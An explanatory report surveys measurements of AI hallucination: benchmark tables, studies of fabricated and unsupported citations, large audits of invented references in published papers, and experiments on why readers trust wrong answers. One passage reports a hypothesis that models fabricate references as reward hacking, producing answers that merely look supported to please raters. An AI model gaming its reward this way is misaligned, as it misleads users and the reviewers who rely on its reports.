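| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | below 79% | 59% | at least 12 | at least 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2 | 4% |

Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2, yet a larger share of its answers were wrong because it could answer fewer questions correctly. Argon's answers were the most trustworthy, but it answered only about half of the questions correctly. The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A researcher who will check everything anyway may prefer Fable, while an official who has no time to check would be safer with Argon.

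Some reports give Gemini 4 Carbon's rate as about 4% and others as about 11%. Both are right, because they refer to different effort settings. The leaderboard's 4% is for medium effort, while the 11% is for high effort and comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October. The version of the test matters just as much. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a 15% rate for Argon on the older version, but a month later its rate on v1.1 was 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed between the two versions (51% to 50%). Artificial Analysis (2026) said in its announcement of v1.1 that it had removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or wrong ones. A rate is therefore hard to use without the test version, effort setting and date.

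A low hallucination rate is not proof of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

Models have improved a great deal on this test since it began. In 2025 GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The questions have changed since then, so the comparison with Fable's 67 is rough, but dropping the easiest questions should have made the test harder.

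### What web search repairs

Web search prevents most errors on short questions with one answer. In the experiment described in the previous section, GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. That leaves little room for improvement, because about 3% of SimpleQA's own answers are thought to be faulty.

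Search works less well when it depends on the model's existing knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that misreads an acronym will search for the wrong thing, and that a model that overestimates its knowledge may not search at all.

HalluHard more closely resembles how a researcher or policy officer uses a chatbot. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One example is how the statistical methods of survival analysis deal with incomplete observations. After each of the first two replies, a second model writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three rounds. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

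The checking is unusually thorough. A program picks out up to five claims from each reply, searches the web for the cited source, and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It then asks whether the source exists with the details given, and whether it supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination. (Programming replies work differently: a whole reply fails if it uses a software package or function that does not exist.)

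Fan and colleagues tested the leading models of late 2025, including two both with and without search. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of replies that failed.

| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
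| GPT-5.2, reasoning | off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | on | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The improvements were largest in research and medicine. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search in law, as did Claude Opus 4.5 in programming, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

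With search on, the link a model gives usually opens and the title is usually right, but the cited work often does not contain what the model says about it. In the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a fabricated or corrupted reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the correct paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says that the test's answers should not change over time.

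They suggest two reasons for this. Titles are widely available online, but a paper's details often appear only in its full text, and many papers are PDFs that the models could not open from a link. GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to read and summarise correctly. If that is right, GPT-5.2's rate is higher partly because it used better sources.

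The test checks whether the source that the model cited supports the claim, so a true claim can fail. The 84% figure for Opus therefore does not mean that 84% of what it wrote about research was false. The checking program also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two postgraduates had labelled by hand, it agreed with them 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right, but 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the latter judgements after about ten hours of work, so the task is difficult for people too. More capable models have since replaced the ones tested and probably do better.

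### Questions about the news

News is hard for models because the facts are newer than their training text, so they have to rely on search. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages and assessed more than 3,000 replies.

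Forty-five percent of the replies had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common, with serious faults such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of replies. Major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini did worst by far, with significant problems in 76% of its replies, mainly because of its sourcing.

The 20% of replies with a major inaccuracy is much closer to a factual error rate than the 45% often quoted as one. Even the 20% includes out-of-date information, such as ChatGPT naming Francis as the current pope after his death, as well as hallucinations. The broadcasters also have an interest in how chatbots credit their journalism, and may have marked sourcing more strictly than an ordinary reader would. Still, 20% is high for assistants that can look things up, and the reviewers were professional journalists checking stories they knew.

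### Working from a supplied document

The evidence is mixed on whether models make few errors when the information they need is in an attached document, as when an official asks for a summary of a report. Google DeepMind (2025) published results in December from FACTS, a suite of tests that separately scores answers from memory, from web search, from a supplied document and about images. In the document test, a reply fails if it contains anything the document does not support. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores on this test of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

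Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the search questions (83.8%) and even on the questions from memory (76.4%) than on the questions about a supplied document. The document results suggest that roughly a third of long replies had something wrong with them, even though the model had the text. They do not show that attaching a document makes a model less reliable, because the parts use different questions and a reply of several paragraphs has many more chances to fail than a one-line answer. The three models scored lower still on questions about images, between 39.2% and 46.1%, which is a reason for caution with charts and photographed pages.

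The same caveat applies to the most striking pair of numbers in that list, Claude 4.5 Opus's accuracy of 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search. Search surely accounts for part of the gap, but the two scores are based on different questions, and accuracy scores put a cautious model at a disadvantage.

Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a test from the industry analyst site AIMultiple, measures how often models invent a figure when the document they are given does not contain the one requested. It used 204 questions and placed the material at the beginning, middle or end of a very long input. In results updated in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 never invented a figure, while GPT-5.5 avoided doing so 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 81.4% of the time, so it invented a figure on almost one question in five. Fable 5 ran as an agent, so it could take several steps to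 look through the text, which may have helped.

When a file never arrives, the model has no text to search for the missing figure. In the closest test, described in the first section, images were removed, and GPT-5 gave confident answers about them far less often than o3. Together these results suggest that newer models are much less likely to invent the contents of a missing source, but still sometimes do. A 2% failure rate is rather high for a department that asks thousands of questions, since it means about 20 failures in every thousand.

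### Everyday conversations

All of the tests so far use questions that somebody chose, often because they were hard. Companies can also measure errors in replies to the kinds of prompts people actually write. In August 2025, OpenAI did this for GPT-5's system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. It took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models browse the web, and had another model with web access check the replies for factual errors.

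With reasoning switched on, 4.5% of GPT-5's factual claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor o3. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5's replies and 22.0% of o3's. Without reasoning, 9.6% of GPT-5's claims were wrong, and 11.6% of its replies had a major error.

On HalluHard, the same reasoning version of GPT-5 failed on 64.8%. Much of the difference must come from the questions, because HalluHard includes questions about papers with only a handful of citations, which few people ask a chatbot about. GPT-5 also had no access to search on HalluHard, and its claims had to be supported by the source it cited, while OpenAI's checker only had to decide whether a claim was true.

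The system card's figures are probably a better guide to casual use than any of the others, but they come from the company that sells the product, and the checker agreed with human reviewers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the checker had usually found a real error. An average over everyone's conversations is also a poor estimate for someone whose work consists mostly of specialist questions. For a historian or a planning officer, the true rate could be much closer to HalluHard's.

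### What raises the rate

An obscure subject is the clearest warning sign that a model's answer may be false. Fan and colleagues asked models about real but little-known artworks and research papers, such as a work in a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations, and about others that the researchers had made up. The models tended to decline questions about the made-up items and to give false answers about the real ones. This fits the previous section's account of partly familiar names, since a made-up title is not familiar at all. It also means that users cannot test a model's reliability by asking about something invented, because a model that declines to answer may still give false information about a minor local scheme.

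Longer replies are also more likely to contain an error. If 2% of a model's claims are wrong and errors are independent, a reply with one claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, while a reply with twenty claims has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one error. In practice errors cluster, so the chance is somewhat lower. More reasoning does not necessarily help. On the legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same error rate at low effort (46.2%) as at high effort (44.8%), but it cited 1,073 different sources at high effort, compared with 734 at low. A reader would have had more to check, and each item was about as likely to be wrong. Reasoning did help GPT-5.2, whose error rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, though the rate was higher at medium effort than at low.

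In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose in later rounds of a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first reply reappeared in later replies. The model's earlier mistakes become part of the input for its later replies, which build on them. In programming the rate fell, apparently because follow-up questions became narrower ("fix this function"). A user who spots a false claim may therefore do better to start a new conversation.

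Error rates also depend on the model. The smallest version of GPT-5 failed on 85.1% of HalluHard, the middle one on 75.9% and the full model on 71.8%. People on a free plan, or in an organisation that bought the cheapest option, may be using a weaker model than those in the news.

The last factor is the easiest to change. Without a document or a search, the model has to rely on memory, and most of the highest rates above come from requests of this kind. A council officer might ask for two pages, with references, on how free bus travel affects truancy in mid-sized towns. The topic is narrow, the answer is long and nothing is attached. The officer could instead find three studies, attach them and ask what each one measured. The model might still misdescribe a study, but the officer could check the answer against the text.

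## Invented references and how many reach print

References have a fixed format, so a model that has seen millions of them can always supply the next part, whether that is a surname, a year, a title, a journal, a volume or a page range. But the correct item depends on the particular paper, and most papers appear in the training text far less often than a capital city does. False combinations of real parts also look plausible, because researchers publish repeatedly on one subject, with the same colleagues and under similar titles.

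In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one fabricated reference. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on such interventions for teenagers and has co-authored work with both Abel and Weisz. The volume number, 18, is plausible for 2022, as are the page numbers. The DOI begins like others from that journal but does not resolve. Joe Shockman, who runs the reference-checking company Grounded AI, calls such references "Frankenstein" citations because they combine pieces of real publications.

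Post-training may add to the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that post-training rewards answers that look supported, and that a fabricated reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. If so, models would invent references partly because references please raters, and not only because the right ones are hard to recall. This hypothesis is plausible, but there are no results yet. The study is designed to test it by comparing versions of the same models from successive stages of training.

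### References from memory

The early experiments date from 2023. In one of them, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder had two ChatGPT models write short papers on 42 topics of the kind set for first-year students in the United States, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes and the origins of purgatory. They then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors.

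Medical topics produced similar or worse results. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* describes two studies. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 47% of 115 references and that only 7% were both real and correct. Gravel and colleagues found that ChatGPT fabricated 69% of references, and that 95% of the fabricated ones named authors who had published relevant work.

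Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, examined whether the rate of invented references varies within a single field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other a specialised review of digital treatments, each with at least 20 references. Depression is the most familiar and most studied of the three, followed by binge eating disorder and then body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance). They searched several databases for every reference, and checked the journal issue itself before concluding that an article did not exist.

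| | Depression | Binge eating disorder | Body dysmorphic disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated, general review | 1 of 35 (3%) | 6 of 36 (17%) | 10 of 31 (32%) |
| Fabricated, specialised review | 3 of 33 (9%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Real references with no errors | 41 of 64 (64%) | 26 of 43 (60%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references, or 20%. The rate was 6% for depression and nearly 30% for both binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which is consistent with the earlier explanation that models do worse on facts that are rare in their training data. Requesting a more specialised review raised the rate sharply for binge eating disorder. For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had the lower rate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

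Of the 141 real references, 64 contained at least one error, most often in the DOI. In total, 56% of the references were fabricated or contained errors. The abstract's figure of "nearly two-thirds" seems to come from swapping the numbers of correct and incorrect references, a mistake that also appears in the discussion section. GPT-4o gave a DOI for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to a real but unrelated article, so a reader who checked only that the link worked would have been falsely reassured. Linardon and colleagues requested each review only once, and a second attempt could have given somewhat different numbers.

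Recent models still fabricate references when they can't search for them. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Seifi and Seyfi asked three models on 10 March 2026 for ten references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain conditions. They switched search off and told the models not to invent anything. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found a wider range, from 10.2% to 98.4%. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained a fabricated reference, and 31.8% were correct in every detail checked. Two of the 26 models declined a substantial share of the requests, which is better than giving a false reference.

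The age of the cited work matters too. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 330,000 references from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science. Across all the models, the share matching no known work rose from 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. Very recent papers barely appear in the training text, if at all, yet researchers often ask for them. By model, the share was again lowest for DeepSeek, at 14%, and highest for Tencent's Hunyuan, at 95%.

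When Xu and colleagues repeated a request, real references were more likely to recur than invented ones. The study of 26 models likewise found that they rarely reproduced fabricated references already in print and usually invented different ones. A blacklist of known fakes would therefore catch few new fakes.

### References from models that can search

Web search greatly reduces fabrication but leaves many smaller errors. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, tested the paid version of ChatGPT in February and March 2026, with search available. They asked 350 questions based on orthopaedic guidelines and received 2,736 references, of which 7.1% were fabricated. The true share may be lower, because they counted real studies missing from PubMed, the main index of medical research, as fabricated. Only 49.3% of the references were correct in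 every detail, and only 28 of the 350 replies had a fully correct list. Errors included titles that blended those of two similar studies and PMIDs, the numbers that identify articles in PubMed, that were wrong by a single digit. ChatGPT determined when to search, and the testers did not record when it did.

The number of references requested may affect fabrication more than the subject alone. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, with search available, for ten references at a time on four cardiology topics and found none fabricated. When they then asked for lists of 11 to 22 clinical studies published before a given date, 17% were fabricated, nearly all of them on an emerging topic. The model probably ran out of suitable studies and invented others, although the added restrictions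 may also have contributed.

An older experiment also suggests that asking for more references can lead chat tools to invent them. In August and September 2024, a group of medical librarians asked six chat tools for articles and then three times for "additional" ones (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*). On the first topic, patient education at hospital discharge, Microsoft's Copilot began with 30 real references and no invented ones, but its next three rounds contained 46 real and 44 invented references. Google's Gemini went from 3 invented references out of 19 in the first round to 20 out of 29 in the last. The pattern was not universal, since ChatGPT invented most of its references from the start. Over both topics, ChatGPT fabricated 70% of its references, the search-based tool Perplexity 3%, and the medical tool OpenEvidence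 none. The products have changed a great deal since then, but demanding a fixed number of references is evidently still risky.

Models also make mistakes when the user already knows which paper to cite. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and lead author of each of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference in BibTeX, a format that reference software reads. All three models could search the web, but only 50.9% of the references were fully correct. The most common fault was minor, a missing detail such as an issue number, and the models fabricated only 1.8% of the individual details.

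Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the paper was. The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy on page numbers fell from 93% for the highly cited papers to 41% for the recent ones. These gaps would have been much smaller if the models had copied what they found online. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on memory even when they search, although new papers are probably also harder to find.

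Models can also invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems, including "deep research" agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, so the pages had probably never existed. This count would also include any real page that had disappeared and that the archive had missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had the highest rate, 13.3%, and gave about 113 links per question. OpenAI's agent gave fewer links, 41 per question, and had a lower rate, 3.5%.

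### An audit of 111 million references

An author can discard a false reference before publishing, so experiments on models cannot show how many end up in the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. Some of the papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where authors post preprints without waiting for peer review. The rest were a random 10% sample of PubMed Central, which holds peer-reviewed articles, mainly in medicine and the life sciences.

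Their matching process had four steps:

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and looked for it in an index built from two large scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It tolerated small differences in spelling. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model went through the rest and removed those that did not appear to be academic works. That left 2.33% unmatched.
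3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again, because the software had garbled some of them, and repeated the search. That left 1.54%.
4. They looked up what remained in Google Scholar. A reference passed if there was a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Some of the references left at the end are real, but no database lists the work or the software misread the title. Such failures occurred at a fairly steady rate until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues count only the excess over that earlier rate. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references matched nothing in 2021 and 14 in every 1,000 did in 2025, they would attribute four in every 1,000 to language models, without being able to say which ones. The method assumes that ordinary failures continued at their old rate.

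| Collection | References checked | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Roughly one in | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 256 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 476 | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 52 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million (from the 10% sample) | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections took in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, whose figure was apparently scaled up from the sample, so the estimate for the year depends heavily on that one collection.

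The estimate is probably low in other respects. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors passes the test. An invented title can pass too once several papers have cited it, since Google Scholar lists cited works that nobody can find. The audit also covers only part of the scientific literature.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer tools, which search for literature and insert references automatically, may explain the delay. On arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. A rise in ordinary carelessness would not obviously produce this pattern, though the pattern does not prove that a model wrote any particular reference.

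Most of the affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by 0.1. On SSRN, the share of heavily affected papers rose more, by 2.0 points, but the share of lightly affected papers rose by 7.4. Removing the worst papers would therefore leave most of the affected papers. A plausible explanation is that authors accept a model's mixture of real and invented suggestions without checking each one.

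Existing checks stop relatively few of these references. arXiv's moderators screen submissions for basic quality but do not routinely audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found a fabrication rate of 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references get through moderation, because moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject.

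They also took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked the published versions in PubMed Central. Of the fabricated references in the preprints, 85.3% were still there after journal review, so authors, reviewers and editors seldom remove one from a paper that they go on to publish. The comparison leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it does not show that peer review misses 85.3% of all the fabricated references it encounters. The problem is not confined to obscure journals. Rates were lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, but there was no clear trend among the rest.

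Xu and colleagues' survey of 94 researchers suggests why invented references reach print. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Among authors, 41.5% admitted pasting reference data into their papers without checking it. The samples were small and made up of volunteers. The true figures could well be higher, since people may be reluctant to admit poor habits.

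### Why another audit found far fewer

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter published in *The Lancet* in May, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) reported 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. They audited nearly 2.5 million open-access PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The audited papers contained 125.6 million references, but they checked only the 97.1 million (77%) that had a PMID.

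For each of these, their software retrieved the article with that PMID and compared its title with the one in the reference. When the titles differed, further software and a language model ruled out harmless explanations, such as an abbreviated title. The researchers then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases. They recorded an error if a title turned up with a different identifier, and a fabrication if it turned up nowhere.

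Three reviewers checked 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, meaning about nine in ten of the references it flagged as fabricated really were. Nobody measured its recall, the share of all fabricated references that it caught. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, said the letter also lacked considerable detail about its methods.

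The proportion of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between 1 January and mid-February 2026. As in Zhao and colleagues' audit, the references were spread thinly, with one or two in 91% of the affected papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an exception, a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated, each tailored to the paper's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists. Two people were core authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal that together contained 15 fabricated references. That looks like the work of a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts or authorship. As Practical Neurology notes, the audit could not establish whether mills, deliberate misconduct or careless use of AI had caused the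 increase.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central took in about 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years, so the other three collections cannot explain the gap. The most likely reason is that the two groups could check different references. Topaz and colleagues excluded every reference without a PMID, which probably removed most of the fabricated ones. An invented article has no PMID of its own, so a reference to one has a PMID only if the model made up a number or if a person or software attached another article's number. In Seifi and Seyfi's experiment, 54% of the fabricated references had neither a DOI nor a PMID.

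The two studies also used different standards of proof. Topaz and colleagues identified individual references and discarded doubtful cases, which reduces false accusations but misses more fabrications. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total statistically, so they could include fabricated references that nobody could confirm individually. But anything else that raised the number of unmatched references after 2022, such as a change in how databases index new work, would inflate their estimate.

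The figure of 4,046 is best read as a minimum for the references checked, although roughly one in ten of those counted may be real. The figure of 146,932 better indicates the scale of the problem but is less certain. Both audits found a sharp rise from mid-2024, so the increase is better established than either total.

### Journal and conference samples

Naddaf and Quill's feature includes an analysis by *Nature* and Grounded AI of just over 4,000 publications from 2025, randomly sampled from five large publishers. Grounded AI's software screened the publications, and journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, at least one reference seemed to point to a work that did not exist. In 22, the references were genuine. The other 13 were unclear, for example because they cited regional journals in other languages.

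Sixty-five out of 4,000 is about 1.6%. If the same were true of the roughly seven million scholarly works published in 2025, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference. This figure counts publications, so it is not directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' 146,932 references. The estimate is rough and probably too low, because the journalists did not check a few hundred other publications that the software flagged as risky, and the sample did not include small publishers, which have fewer resources for checking.

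Journals receive many more fake references than they print. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Shockman says that his company's software flags roughly ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion of them. This is compatible with the finding that 85.3% of fake references persist from preprint to journal, because his comparison includes manuscripts that editors reject. However, he sells the software, and nobody has independently confirmed his tenfold figure.

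Computer science conferences have had more scrutiny than most journals. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, ran the scan and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of the papers, about 1%. Three to five reviewers had assessed each paper.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one reference to a non-existent work at ACL and two related language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. Naddaf and Quill put the share of affected papers at about 0.3% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 references with invented details in 14 papers. The number of such references at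 the field's SIGCSE conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. One of the 30 had a real title and venue but an entirely false list of authors, so it was corrupted rather than strictly fabricated.

ICLR, another AI conference, screened submissions for its 2026 meeting before acceptance. GPTZero checked more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 in about 1,000 manuscripts. The organisers rejected manuscripts with confirmed hallucinations but declined to say how many there were. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the organisers also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

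Xu and colleagues' audit is a useful check on the others because it includes papers from as early as 2020. Their software flagged 2,530 references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and sixteen assistants spent about a month reviewing the flagged references. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid reference, rising to 1.61% in 2025. The earlier figure shows that people were producing untraceable or badly garbled references before chatbots were common. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, and Xu and colleagues traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website where conferences publish papers and reviews. Someone auditing only papers from 2025 could easily have blamed a language model for that error.

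### Which false references matter most

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that Topaz and colleagues' audit was "simplistic" because it treated all fabricated references alike. He and David Resnik argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) that the seriousness of a fabricated reference depends on how it is used. One in an introduction may support only a passing remark, but a systematic review uses the results of earlier studies as its data, so inventing one of those studies amounts to inventing data.

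Topaz partly agrees. He favours retraction when fabricated references are central to a paper's conclusions, and correction when one or two are incidental. His audit found a rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000 papers), which is worrying because clinical guidelines rely on reviews. But many review articles are informal surveys of a field, so this does not show how often an invented study was used in a calculation. Hosseini's distinction is sound, but a person would have to read each paper to apply it. The totals still help readers judge how far to trust an unchecked reference list.

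Hosseini's second objection is that fabricated references are the "low-hanging fruit". He considers the inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations of real works that AI tools also produce a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues likewise describe unsupported citations as more common and harder to detect than fabricated ones. Software can check whether a title exists by searching a database, but checking whether a work supports a claim requires reading it. Neither of the two large audits attempted this.

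Tests of models suggest that unsupported citations are more common than invented ones. On the HalluHard research questions, claims unsupported by the cited source were at least four times as common as fabricated or corrupted references for both models tested with search. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 scored above the average for senior trainees on an orthopaedic examination, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented the source. These faults occurred with both right and wrong answers, so a correct answer did not show that its references were sound.

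These figures may not hold for published papers, because authors may read a source and correct what the model wrote about it. In Xu and colleagues' survey, though, 17% of those who used AI tools said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Researchers also misdescribed sources long before they had chatbots, and CIDRAP reports that about one reference in four in medical journals contains an error of some kind. An audit of how many unsupported citations language models have added would need an earlier baseline, like the one Zhao and colleagues used for titles, and far more reading.

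## How to check a citation or a fact by hand

Readers can identify most false references by looking them up. Experiments show that they seldom do, and that they often trust an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true.

### Why readers miss the errors

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because online text rarely mentions these and the model they used got almost all of them wrong. Participants could decline any question. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 3%. In another, access to the model raised average confidence from 30 points to 76 and cut the share of correct answers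 from 28% to 10%. Even when each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, people with the model got only 17% right, about half the score of people without it. Because the researchers chose questions the model would get wrong, the fall in accuracy is weak evidence about ordinary use. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because it also occurred when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

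People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants no longer told the two apart. Someone drafting a briefing usually gets no feedback on whether a reference was real.

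People also trust longer answers more than they should. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Long explanations made them more confident than short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the model's stated confidence. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

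Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with links to sources in a study of 308 people answering difficult factual questions. When the model's answer was wrong, participants answered correctly 22% of the time if they saw only that answer, 17% if it came with an explanation, and 32% if it came with sources instead. Yet 189 of the 308 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, those who opened a source got 37% right, compared with 24% for those who didn't open the links. Part of that difference may be because more careful people click more. The sources were also all real and mostly relevant, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere.

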